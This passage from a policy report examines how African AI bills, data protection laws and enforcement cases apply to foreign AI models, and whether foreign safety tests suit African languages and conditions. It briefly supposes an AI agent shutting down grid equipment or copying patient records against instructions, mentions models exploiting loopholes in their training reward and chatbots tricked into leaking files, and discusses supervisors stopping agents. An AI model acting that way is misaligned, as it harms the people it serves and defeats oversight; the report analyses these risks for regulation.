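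A government can use such a framework to decide which systems its ministries buy, but a company that ignores the framework breaks no law, wherever it is based. The table applies the same five questions to the Kenyan bill, the Ethiopian policy and the three strategies. The last column does not apply to the AI bills that Nigerian and Egyptian lawmakers have separately proposed.

| | Kenya: AI Bill, 2026 | Ethiopia: National AI Policy, 2024 | Morocco, Nigeria and Egypt: national strategies |
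|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Committee recommends that the Senate not proceed | In effect as government policy | Published as government policy |
| Does it cover general-purpose models? | Yes, through a broad definition of AI, but with no specific duties | No binding rules | No binding rules; Morocco says most about advanced AI |
| Does it reach companies abroad? | Unclear: the definition of a provider is not limited to Kenya, but no clause extends the law abroad | No duties on companies | No duties on companies |
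| Does it require anything before release? | No; it requires assessments before high-risk deployment | No; the policy foresees impact assessments for high-risk uses | No; Nigeria has a framework for assessing risks |
| Who enforces it? | A new AI Commissioner, with the courts | The AI Institute coordinates | No enforcement through the courts |
| What are the penalties? | Up to five million shillings, two years in prison, or both | None specific to AI | None |

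### South Africa's withdrawn policy

South Africa spent two years preparing its draft AI policy. Mondli Gungubele, then communications minister, presented a draft AI plan at a national summit on 5 April 2024. His department published a policy framework that August and received 32 submissions. The full draft then passed a socio-economic impact assessment, and the senior officials who coordinate policy across departments agreed to it. Cabinet approved it for public comment on 25 March 2026, and the department published it in the Government Gazette on 10 April.

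The South African government intended its draft AI policy to develop into a law, with seven new public bodies to enforce it, but the draft was not itself a bill. UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) reproduces a notice in which the department called the draft "a work-in-progress" and a starting point.

| Proposed body | What it would do |
|---|---|
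| National AI Commission | Coordinate the policy and monitor progress |
| AI Regulatory Authority | Audit systems, monitor compliance and issue certificates |
| National AI Safety Institute | Work with foreign counterparts on safety science and write safety guidelines |
| AI Ethics Board | Enforce ethical rules and address bias |
| AI Ombudsperson | Let citizens challenge decisions made with AI and seek redress |
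| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate people harmed by AI when it is unclear who is liable |
| Monitoring centre | Track the efficiency of public services |

The regulator and the safety institute could have given South Africa much of what it needed to set rules for foreign models. The institute's staff could have learned what to test for, and the regulator could have refused to certify a model that failed. But the draft did not settle the regulator's structure, and commentators complained that it left responsibilities and funding unclear. They also found little in it about South Africa's dependence on foreign AI infrastructure. Parliament would have had to decide in a later act whether foreign developers needed a certificate.

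The Insurance Superfund was more unusual. It was modelled on the Road Accident Fund, which compensates people injured on South African roads. A person harmed by AI could get money from a South African fund without first proving whether the hospital, the software company or the foreign developer was at fault. This would help victims even where the courts could not reach the developer, but it would do less to make the developer careful unless the developer had to pay into the fund.

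The policy was already behind schedule when the draft came out. The government was to finish it and deal with unacceptable risks in the first of three phases, the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended ten days earlier, on 31 March 2026.

The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft policy on 26 April because its reference list included sources that an AI system had apparently made up. Khusela Diko, who chairs the parliamentary committee on communications, had called for its withdrawal the day before. Malatsi said the false references were more than a technical problem and had damaged the draft's integrity and credibility.

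Four officials, including a chief director, were then suspended during an internal investigation, and two independent law firms took on the disciplinary process and a review of policy documents. Alexandre Essome, who co-chairs the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Sustainable Development, supported the withdrawal but thought some of the ideas, including the superfund, were worth saving. A replacement would presumably have to go back to Cabinet before the public could comment again.

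The episode is strong evidence of poor checking. The draft went through an impact assessment, review by senior officials from across the government, and Cabinet, yet apparently nobody looked up the references. A department that fails to check the references in its own document would have trouble checking a developer's safety report, which may run to hundreds of pages and describe tests that outsiders cannot easily repeat.

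The episode is weaker evidence about whether South African officials can design sensible rules. A policy with false references can still contain good proposals, although readers can no longer tell which ones rested on real research. The same mistake happens outside Africa. In 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references. Neither pressure from foreign developers nor a lack of legal power to regulate them caused the South African draft to fail.

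### How much do governments care about AI safety?

Laws depend partly on what governments consider urgent, which Iluobe and Selvan tried to measure. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and other public statements about AI that ten African governments and the African Union (AU) issued between 2023 and 2026. They also examined national strategies, policy frameworks and the AU's Continental Strategy. They read every document in full and rated it by hand for tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety. They decided against using software to sort the texts by topic because the sample was too small and varied.

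Every strategy received the top rating for development, as did the public statements of every government except Morocco's. Nigeria connects AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. The strategies differed much more on safety. Of the thirteen national strategies, two rated high (Morocco and Nigeria), four medium to high (Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda), one medium (South Africa) and six low (Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia).

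Even a high rating is little evidence that a strategy addresses frontier models. Iluobe and Selvan distinguish "proximate" safety, which covers harms from existing systems, from "structural" safety, which covers longer-term dangers such as extreme concentration of power, the loss of human oversight and AI systems that pursue goals harmful to people. Governments wrote overwhelmingly about proximate harms, especially disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Some proximate harms could also be severe. Cybercrime counts as proximate, for example, but an AI-assisted attack on a power grid could cause losses on a national scale. A strategy that takes cybersecurity seriously may therefore offer some protection against severe AI risk without mentioning it.

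One explanation is that safety is a luxury for governments short of electricity, clinics and teachers. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this but argue that the harms are not distant. They point to altered audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election campaign and to attempts to influence Ghana's presidential election with generative AI. They also think large technology companies help set governments' priorities. Familiar harms also get priority more easily because they have identifiable victims and fit existing laws.

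The study supports its main finding better than its individual ratings. It uses thirty-five statements from eleven sources, about three each, and the authors left out some material because of language barriers. The ratings are judgments, and the paper reports no test of whether a second reader would give the same ones. The paper also gives the number of countries with strategies inconsistently, as twelve in the introduction and thirteen in the methods section and the table. The text puts South Africa ahead of Nigeria on governance, but Nigeria's strategy has the higher safety rating. The paper does not specify whether the South African document was the withdrawn draft.

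A single rating can mislead. Ethiopia's strategy, for example, scored medium to high on safety, while its public statements scored low. Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that neither score measures what a government does. Their sample also consists of the countries most engaged with AI. Most African states have no national AI strategy, and Iluobe and Selvan expect safety to get even less attention in those states.

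## How far do African data protection laws govern foreign AI models?

Most African countries have no AI law, but most have a data protection law in force. These laws give people rights over information about themselves and place duties on the organisations that use it. In Kenya and Nigeria, the duties extend to companies with no office in the country, so they apply to a foreign developer that trains a model on Kenyans' posts or stores Nigerians' conversations. The laws are much less useful against severe AI risks, which need not involve personal data.

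### Laws and authorities

In April 2026, 44 African countries had a data protection law and 37 had a working authority to enforce one, according to CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a dashboard from a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The dashboard covers 54 countries but lists only seven without a general law, which leaves three unaccounted for. iAfrica (2026) cites slightly higher figures from a report by the French development agency and the Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi policy organisation, with about 45 laws and 39 working authorities, up from fewer than ten authorities in 2015. On either count, national data laws cover far more of the continent than the Malabo Convention does.

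Three more African countries, Djibouti, The Gambia and Burundi, passed data protection laws between June 2025 and January 2026, according to MyJoyOnline (2026). Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)* (2026) found authorities in Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania stepping up enforcement.

A functioning data protection authority may still oversee only a small part of its market. Vincent Olatunji, head of the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC), said in an October 2026 interview that the year's audit filings and registrations were below 5% of the expected level (EconoTimes, *NDPC Chief Says Compliance Filings Were Below 5% of Expected Level*, 2026). The expectation may have been too high, but a shortfall that large suggests that many organisations inside Nigeria are failing to file or register too.

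### What the laws require

Data protection law divides responsibility between controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. An AI developer can be a controller for the text it trains on and a processor for the documents that a business customer sends to its model.

Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019) covers data controllers and processors outside Kenya if they process the personal data of people in the country. The *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* has an almost identical clause. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 is narrower, covering a foreign company only if it uses some means of processing inside South Africa. A local data centre clearly counts, but a regulator would have to argue that a customer's phone does too.

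| | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated decisions | Right not to be subject to them, with exceptions; written notice and a right to reconsideration | Right not to be subject to them, with exceptions; right to human intervention and to contest the decision | Restricted where they rest on a profile of someone's creditworthiness, health or conduct |
| Transfers abroad | Proof of safeguards, or a listed need such as a contract | Adequate protection at the receiving end, or a listed ground such as consent | Adequate protection at the receiving end, or a listed ground such as consent |
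| Impact assessment | Before high-risk processing, with the report due 60 days ahead | Before high-risk processing | A duty of the company's information officer |
| Registration | Controllers and processors above set thresholds | Controllers and processors "of major importance" | Information officers |
| Maximum administrative fine | 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower | 10 million naira or 2% of gross revenue, whichever is greater (for those "of major importance") | 10 million rand |

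For a large company, the choice between "lower" and "greater" in the last row makes a large difference to the maximum fine. The Kenyan Data Commissioner can fine a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion at most about $39,000. The Nigerian commission could fine the same developer up to $200 million, if it can count worldwide revenue.

Nigeria's data protection act may not require some foreign developers to register, even though they have duties under it. The registration requirement covers controllers and processors of major importance, and the definition quoted in DataGuidance's *Nigeria* (2023) includes only those "domiciled, resident in, or operating in Nigeria". Elsewhere, the act distinguishes companies that operate in Nigeria from those that only process Nigerians' data from abroad. The commission might therefore know very little about what data developers in the second group hold.

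Nigeria also limits imported norms on data transfers. An international transfer code or certification scheme can become a national standard only if the National Assembly approves it. The commission may still rely on another country's finding that a place protects data adequately, if that country considered similar factors.

Training is the hardest use of data to fit into these laws. The text that developers collect from the internet is full of personal data, and they need a lawful basis for using it. Asking millions of people for consent is impractical, and most of them have no contract with the developer. The developer would probably claim a "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data for its own purposes unless people's rights outweigh them. Nigeria rules this out if the person would not reasonably have expected the use, and someone who posted on a Lagos football forum in 2012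 could hardly have expected the post to be used to train a chatbot.

The Kenyan act also requires companies to collect personal data directly from the person it describes, with exceptions that include public records and anything the person has deliberately made public. A blogger's own posts fit the second exception, but a neighbour's posts about the blogger may not. Companies also need express consent to use personal data commercially, unless another law authorises the use and the person knew about it when the company collected the data. Read literally, this consent requirement would outlaw much commercial training on Kenyans' data, though a court might well read it more narrowly.

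Kenyans can also ask a company to erase data it has no right to keep. A developer can easily delete a stored conversation, but removing one person's information from a trained model is much harder because no particular weight holds it.

### A Nairobi lender and a foreign chatbot

Suppose a small lender in Nairobi pays an American developer for access to a chatbot and uses it to screen loan applicants. Applicants type in their income, rent and family circumstances. The model runs on servers abroad and scores each applicant, and the lender's software rejects anyone below a cutoff.

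The lender is the controller, because it chose to screen people this way. The developer is a processor as long as it only does what the lender instructs. The Kenyan act would divide their duties roughly as follows.

| Duty | Lender | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Register with the Data Commissioner | Yes, if it meets the thresholds | Yes, if it meets the thresholds |
| Have a lawful basis | Yes, such as consent or steps towards a loan contract | Needs its own basis if it uses the data for its own purposes |
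| Choose a reliable processor and sign a contract with it | Yes | Must follow the lender's instructions |
| Tell applicants about automated decisions and reconsider on request | Yes, because it makes the decision | No |
| Report a data breach | To the Commissioner within 72 hours | To the lender, within 48 hours where practicable |
| Compensate people for damage | Yes, unless it proves it was not responsible | Only if it broke a processor's duties or the lender's lawful instructions |

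The rule on automated decisions applies directly to the lender's software. An applicant has a right not to be subject to a decision made by a machine alone if it affects them significantly. The lender could claim an exception for decisions necessary to enter into a contract, but automation may not be necessary if a loan officer could read the applications instead. Even if the exception applies, the lender must notify the applicant in writing, and the applicant can ask for a new decision that isn't made by a machine alone. The right might not apply if an officer approves each score before the letter goes out, and the act does not specify how much attention the officer must pay.

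To send the applications abroad, the lender would also need every applicant's consent. Kenyan law allows sensitive data to be processed outside the country only with the person's consent and confirmation of appropriate safeguards. It counts property details, marital status and the names of family members as sensitive, along with health and ethnic origin, and a loan application contains most of these details.

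High-risk processing also requires an impact assessment. The act assigns this to "a data controller or data processor" without specifying which one. The lender would probably write it, since it knows what the system is for, but would need the developer to explain how the model handles data.

If the developer keeps the applications to train its next model, it becomes a controller for that use, because the act treats a processor that goes beyond its instructions as a controller. It would then need its own lawful basis, and applicants could claim compensation from it directly.

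If the model scores applicants from one ethnic community lower than others with the same income, the lender is liable for the damage, even though it did not build the model and cannot inspect its weights. The developer is probably not liable under this act if it followed the lender's instructions. A large bank might negotiate a contract that makes the developer share the cost, but a small lender usually has to accept standard terms.

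If the lender downloaded an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and ran it on its own server in Nairobi, the data would stay in Kenya and Moonshot would process none of it. Every duty in the table would then fall on the lender.

### Nigeria's cases against Meta

Nigeria has done more than most countries to test such duties against a foreign technology company. Two of its regulators and a group of private applicants have taken action against Meta, the American owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

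Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) brought the largest case. It began investigating in 2020, worked with the data protection regulator for 38 months, and on 19 July 2024 ordered Meta and WhatsApp to pay $220 million. The order listed five violations, according to JURIST's *Nigeria consumer protection agency fines Meta $220M for data privacy violations* (2024). The FCCPC relied on competition law and a 2019 data regulation rather than the 2023 act. FCCPC's *Violations* (2025) reports that a tribunal upheld the penalty on 25 April 2025 and confirmed the commission's power to act on privacy, but struck out one of the commission's orders. The tribunal added $35,000 in costs and gave the companies 60 days to pay, according to Nairametrics (2025). Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026) reports that Meta was negotiating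 an out-of-court settlement in September 2026.

The NDPC had less success using the 2023 act. After a 17-month investigation covering the data of over 60 million Nigerians, it ordered Meta in February 2025 to pay $32.8 million, get specific consent for targeted advertising and stop sending data abroad without approval. Meta sued and threatened to shut down its operations in Nigeria. They settled on 30 October 2025, and a court approved the deal four days later.

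The regulator gave up the fine and nearly all of its specific demands, according to certified court documents that the newspaper Premium Times obtained (allAfrica, *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta*, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, agreed to pay the regulator's lawyers, and promised its "best endeavours" to improve. PPC Land had earlier reported that Meta paid the $32.8 million, but the settlement terms it quotes set aside the orders that contained the fine, which supports the Premium Times account. The settlement also stops the NDPC from bringing new proceedings over the same matters.

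The NDPC defends the deal as a way to correct a company's behaviour without harming business. In June 2026 it launched, with Meta's support, a two-year programme on privacy awareness, compliance and training, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026). Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, told Premium Times that the act already required most of what Meta had promised. His criticism seems right. The commission gained little it could not have demanded already, and a regulator that runs programmes with a company's support may find it harder to punish that company later.

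Private applicants got further on the law, though they won little money. On 25 September 2026, a judge of the Lagos High Court ruled for a rights organisation and five individuals who objected to Meta's use of their data for advertising. Meta argued that it needed the data to perform its contract with users. The judge rejected this, holding that accepting general terms is not the same as agreeing to be profiled. The judge also held that Meta, rather than its users, sends their data abroad, and that the transfers were unlawful.

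The applicants had asked for $200 million in total and were awarded $100,000 (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). Meta also had eight weeks, until 20 November, to file a sworn statement that its operations in Nigeria complied with the act. It can appeal, and a higher court may rule differently.

The ruling could matter to AI developers that train on chatbot conversations. A developer might say that users accepted this when they signed up, but a Nigerian court that followed the Lagos ruling would require a separate agreement. The Lagos case took only 254 days from filing to judgment, while the FCCPC case took more than four years from the start of the investigation to the tribunal's ruling.

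### Kenya's ruling on Worldcoin

Unlike Nigeria's regulators, Kenya secured the destruction of the data. Worldcoin, a digital identity project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, scanned people's irises to establish that each account belonged to a real human. In return, it gave them cryptocurrency worth about 7,000 shillings, or a little over $50. More than 350,000 Kenyans registered within a week of the launch, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*.

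On 5 May 2025 the High Court in Nairobi found that Worldcoin had breached the Data Protection Act and the constitutional right to privacy. Digital Policy Alert's *High Court in Nairobi ordered Worldcoin to delete biometric data* records that the company had no valid registration. It also had no adequate impact assessment, and the court objected to its buying people's consent with cryptocurrency. The court banned further collection until the company did a proper assessment, according to the Katiba Institute, the Kenyan organisation that brought the case. It also ordered the company to delete the existing data within seven days under the Data Commissioner's supervision, as Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin’s Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion* (2025) reported. The Commissioner's office later confirmed that the company had erased all the iris scans from 2023, according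 to RegTech Africa.

Enforcement was easier against Worldcoin than it would be against a model developer. Worldcoin needed people and scanning equipment in Kenya, so it could not continue there in defiance of the court. It also held the scans as separate records that it could find and delete. A developer that had trained a model on Kenyans' posts could work entirely from abroad, and complying with an order to delete the data might require retraining the whole model.

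Regulators have also acted against other companies that build AI. In July 2025, Uganda's data protection office ordered Google to register within 30 days. Meta also develops AI. But the Ugandan order was about registration and the Nigerian cases were about social media and advertising, so none of them tested how the law applies to a language model. Olatunji has said the NDPC plans to regulate AI, though he gave no timetable.

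### Harm without personal data

The Kenyan act defines personal data as information about "an identified or identifiable natural person", and its main duties apply only when somebody processes such data. A model that explains how to disable a substation's control software may never process any. The Data Commissioner would therefore have no obvious right to see the results of the cyberattack tests that Britain and the United States ran on Kimi K3, or to demand similar tests.

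The same is true when a model acts against its instructions. If a power company told an AI agent to monitor its equipment and the agent shut the equipment down, this could cut off a city, but it would not breach a data protection law. If a hospital's agent copied patient records to an outside server, the law would apply, and the hospital would probably have to report a breach within 72 hours. But its duties would concern the exposed records, not the risk of the model doing the same thing elsewhere.

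Kenya's rule about processors that exceed their instructions looks relevant, but it was written for companies. If a developer's model used a lender's data in an unauthorised way, a court might conceivably treat the developer as the controller. That would make the developer responsible for the data, but it would not require anyone to test the model beforehand.

### Could impact assessments cover dangerous capabilities?

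It could be argued that data protection laws already have a suitable tool in the impact assessment. It is done before the processing, examines risks and can lead to a ban, as happened with Worldcoin. Kenya and Nigeria both require one when processing is likely to create a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms", which presumably include the right to life. Chatbot developers process personal data because they store conversations with identifiable users. A regulator could tell them to include their safety evaluation results in the assessment.

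Nigeria's data protection regulator, the NDPC, has already tried to use its powers for much more than keeping data secure. In February 2025, it ordered Meta to assess how its algorithms affected human rights and the country's "peaceable, democratic development". The NDPC dropped the demand in the settlement, so the court never decided whether it was lawful.

Kenya's act defines the assessment more narrowly, as covering the effect "on the protection of personal data". The government could add general-purpose AI to the kinds of high-risk processing listed in Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022). The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that these already include biometric and genetic data. More developers would then have to write assessments, but the assessments would still be about data. Nigeria's definition is a better candidate for covering other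 risks because it refers to the "risks and impact" of processing personal data, and the NDPC can make regulations under it.

Some safety tests would fit even the narrow definition. If an attacker can trick a chatbot into revealing other customers' files, personal data is at risk, and a regulator could reasonably ask how often the trick works. It could ask the same about an agent with access to medical records. A test of whether the model can help make a biological weapon has no comparable connection to users' data. A developer could challenge a demand for those results in court and would have a good chance of winning.

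The assessment may also come from the wrong company. In Nigeria the controller must carry it out, and in the lending example the controller is the lender. A small lender can describe how it uses applicants' data, but it has no way to find out whether the model can attack a computer network. Its assessment would also come long after the developer released the model.

A parliament could remove the legal obstacle by amending the definition to include a model's capabilities, even when no personal data is involved. The data protection authority would then receive reports on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would need staff who could judge the quality of tests.

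## Do safety tests designed elsewhere work in African conditions?

Some safety tests designed elsewhere work in African conditions. Kenya can use a British test of whether a model can help design a toxin, because the result doesn't depend on where the model is used. The safety of a model's advice in a clinic also depends on local conditions, such as which language the patient speaks, how many nurses are on duty and whether the power stays on. Developers mostly test under conditions unlike those in much of Africa. Direct evidence on how much this matters is thin, and consists mainly of one conceptual paper and a few government tests of models that are now old.

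### The portability problem

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for local testing. It draws on research on disasters, infrastructure and machine learning, and includes no model tests. It can therefore make it plausible that foreign tests miss some dangers in Africa, but it can't show how many they miss or identify a model that passed abroad and failed in Africa.

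Safety testers imagine a way a model could cause harm, then check how it behaves in that situation. They can't test every combination of user, language and surroundings, and most choose Western settings. Ireri and colleagues borrow two terms for the mistakes that can follow. In the "framing trap", testers examine a model's answers but ignore the people and equipment around it. In the "portability trap", people assume that a system that worked in one society will be just as safe in another.

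The main example is healthcare. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage.

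A model can be equally accurate in two places but do more harm in one of them, and a test of accuracy alone would not detect the difference. If a model misses one in every hundred cases of an infectious disease, testers at a well-staffed hospital might accept this because a doctor also sees each patient. In a clinic with one nurse and no working laboratory, nobody may notice a missed case until the disease has spread.

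Failures can also spread between services. When the grid goes down, water pumps, phone masts and clinics may stop working too. Ireri and colleagues argue that many African systems are essential, depend closely on each other and have little spare capacity, so a bad recommendation from a model could do more damage there than elsewhere.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

The paper breaks risk into three parts to work out which dangers deserve a local test. The hazard is the source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets the hazard do damage, and exposure is how much people and systems come into contact with the hazard.

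A strategy that works against a hazard in one region can fail against the same hazard in another. In 1955, the World Health Organization began a global campaign to eradicate malaria, using much the same strategy, built on sustained spraying, nearly everywhere. The campaign succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where health services were weaker and the disease affected a much larger area. Ireri and colleagues suggest that a programme to reduce cases might have worked better there than an attempt to eliminate them.

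With AI, the hazard might be a militia that uses a frontier model to write calls for violence in a local language. The vulnerability would be a shortage of fact-checkers and trusted officials. Exposure would include people who have never been online, because the messages could reach them by radio, text message or word of mouth. A developer in San Francisco can test whether its model will write the messages, but it would need people who know the area to estimate their effects.

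The paper adds two conditions that a severe AI risk must meet. The first is amplification, which means the harm would not have crossed the threshold for "severe" without frontier AI. A riot that would have killed 50 people counts if AI-written incitement raised the toll to 3,000, but not if 3,000 people would have died anyway. The second condition is suddenness. A thousand deaths spread over ten years would be what the paper calls a social effect of AI, because governments have time to respond.

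These conditions keep the list of severe risks short, which helps testers with little money. But amplification is very hard to judge in advance, since nobody can observe how a riot would have unfolded without the model. The conditions also exclude most of what African governments say they worry about, such as bias and lost jobs. And because the framework covers existing dangers that AI could make worse, it is little help with entirely new ones, as Ireri and colleagues acknowledge.

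### How large is a severe loss?

A threshold for severe harm affects which dangers a developer looks for and what it must tell a government. Ireri and colleagues compare several existing thresholds and propose their own. One of the existing thresholds comes from SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks.

| Source | Deaths or serious injuries | Economic harm |
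|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 version | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 version | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands over months, or hundreds within weeks | 5% of a country's gross domestic product (GDP) |

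The developers' figures are far too high for African economies. A loss of $100 billion equals 5% of GDP only in a $2 trillion economy, and no African economy is half that size. The paper compares the effect of a $200 billion loss on Kenya and Britain. The loss would be about one and a half times Kenya's GDP of roughly $130 billion, but only about 6% of Britain's. Kenya would reach the proposed 5% threshold at $6.5 billion, which is too small a loss to be severe on economic grounds under either developer's definition.

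California's $1 billion threshold equals 5% of GDP in a $20 billion economy. By a rough count, about half of Africa's 54 economies are smaller than that, including those of Rwanda, Togo and Sierra Leone. At the extreme, São Tomé and Príncipe has a GDP of about $822 million, so a loss of $41 million would reach the 5% threshold. A loss of $900 million would exceed the country's annual GDP and still fall below California's threshold.

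In larger economies, the comparison reverses. A billion dollars is less than 1% of Kenya's GDP, so California's monetary threshold is much lower there than the African proposal's. California's threshold for deaths is lower in every country. An AI-enabled attack that killed 60 people in Lomé would count as a catastrophe under California's law but would not count as severe under the African proposal. Ireri and colleagues based their figures partly on recent African atrocities, such as the killing of hundreds of civilians in the Ethiopian town of Axum in about 24 hours in November 2020.

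The dollar comparisons are only approximate, because GDP measures the value of what a country produces in a year, not property damage. A fire in a disused warehouse destroys property but barely affects output. If an attack shut down mobile payments for a month, shops would lose sales and output would fall, but no property would be damaged. An event could therefore meet the 5% threshold without causing any of the property damage that SB 53 counts.

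At the São Tomé threshold of $41 million, developers would have to treat every model that could help cause such a loss as a severe danger, and a great many ordinary models would qualify. In 2016, hackers stole almost twice that amount, $81 million, from Bangladesh's central bank without any frontier model. The amplification condition excludes some of these models, but developers must still decide whose GDP counts, since they often release one model to Britain and São Tomé on the same day. Ireri and colleagues want thresholds that suit the region where people use the model, but they don't explain how a developer should combine several thresholds into one decision about release.

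### Finding local threats on a small budget

Before designing a test, evaluators need a threat model, which is an account of who or what could cause harm, how, and what might stop it. Ireri and colleagues review several established threat-modelling methods and match them to African conditions.

The cheapest method is reference class forecasting, in which researchers look at what happened in similar past events and adjust for what is new about AI. For AI-written incitement, they could study earlier cases where messages spread faster than the authorities could respond. This needs little more than desk research. Scenario planning is also cheap. People describe several plausible futures and ask whether a proposed policy would work in each, which they can do in a village hall without an internet connection.

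Where a country has few AI specialists, the paper recommends a form of structured expert elicitation in which experts estimate probabilities and the organisers give more weight to those who did well on questions with known answers. AI specialists, who may be abroad, can estimate what a model will be able to do, while local health officials and conflict analysts estimate what would happen if someone used it in their area.

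The most demanding method is system-theoretic process analysis. Analysts map the chain of control from the AI system through its operators, sensors and regulators, and look for places where control could fail. They might find that a slow connection would keep a supervisor from stopping an AI agent in time, and recommend that the agent halt by default when the connection drops. The paper recommends this method for states with weak institutions, even though it takes a lot of time and detailed knowledge of the system. Its general advice to start with quick assessments and look harder only at risks that might cross the threshold is more practical.

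Researchers may have to collect local data from scratch, and according to the paper, a carefully localised test could also arrive too late to affect a decision about deployment. New frontier models come out every few months, so an evaluation that takes a year may describe a model that few people still use.

### What tests in African languages have found

Language is the local condition that researchers have measured most directly. In 2025 Wiaterek and colleagues reported that language models systematically did better in English than in African languages, and made more false claims in the African languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap from an international pilot test in November 2024. The US AI Safety Institute gave Meta's Llama 3.1 the same knowledge test in 14 languages, and the model scored substantially higher in English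 than in Yoruba or Swahili.

African researchers have since built much broader tests. Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, led two that appeared in 2025. AfroBench covers 64 languages and 15 kinds of task, and IrokoBench has human translations of three tasks into 17 languages. Adan and colleagues point out that many AfroBench tasks were adapted from English, so a low score may partly reflect the adaptation rather than the model's ability.

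Safety is harder to measure than accuracy because somebody has to judge whether an answer could do harm. The most useful evidence for Africa comes from a joint exercise in February 2025 by safety institutes and government offices from nine members of an international network, including Kenya. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testers put up to 699 prompts on matters such as privacy, crime and intellectual property to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Human annotators then checked the answers, and their judgment took precedence. Kenya's institute did this for Kiswahili (Swahili).

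On average across the languages, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards generally worked slightly less well in Japanese, Mandarin and Kiswahili than in English, but every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of harm. For a Kenyan ministry choosing between them, that difference would have mattered more than the gap between English and other languages.

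The Kenyan annotators also found problems that had more to do with competence. The Kiswahili answers contained more invented material than the English ones, and some repeated the question or answered a different one. Others were partly or wholly in English. A patient who asks about a medicine in Kiswahili and gets a reply in English may be no better off than if the model had refused.

A second joint exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out tasks. In the Kiswahili chapter of *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Kenya's institute describes three kinds of user: one who openly intends harm, one who means well but gives risky or ambiguous instructions, and one whose harmless request becomes dangerous if the agent is careless. The institute also wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation.

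The exercise exposed a weakness in using automated judges. Adan and colleagues report that the judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the judge model. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In the earlier language exercise, the judge and the Kenyan annotators had disagreed in no more than 5% of Kiswahili cases. An automated judge can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but if it can't reliably follow what an agent did in Kiswahili, testers have to pay Kiswahili speakers to read the results. Tests in Hausa or Oromo may need the same.

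None of this shows how today's frontier models behave in Kiswahili, because the two models in the language exercise date from 2024 and the network had published no newer joint exercise by October 2026. Vij and colleagues also list limitations, including a single run in each language, few reviewers and translated prompts that still referred to Japanese celebrities. Kiswahili is one of the most widely spoken languages in Africa, so a good result in it would be weak evidence about a language with far less text for models to learn from.

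### Which tests can countries share?

Ireri and colleagues concluded that misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what people intend, is unlikely to take a specifically African form. Developers everywhere train models with the same mathematical methods and similar designs, so a model that learns to exploit loopholes in the measure its training rewards will do so in Lagos as well as in London.

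Only the data differ much by region. African users write in other languages and about situations that were rare in training. The paper argues that this can expose a fault the model already had, but does not create a new kind of fault. It bases this on how machine learning works and does not compare failure rates between countries. The conclusion is persuasive for closed models, because customers on every continent usually use the same weights.

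African regulators could therefore rely on foreign work for much of the expensive testing. Kenya, for example, wouldn't need to redo the science behind tests for deception or for the ability to help with a biological weapon. The same is true of the British and American test of Kimi K3's ability to attack a simulated company network. A regulator would still have to interpret the result. If a local power company's defences are weaker than the simulated network's, a model that stalled halfway through the test might fully break into the company's network.

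Some foreign tests are worth repeating under local conditions. Researchers could run a test for deceptive behaviour with the same tasks in Amharic, or give the AI agent an internet connection that keeps dropping. Inspect, a free testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, lets them change the language or the test environment while keeping the rest of the test the same.

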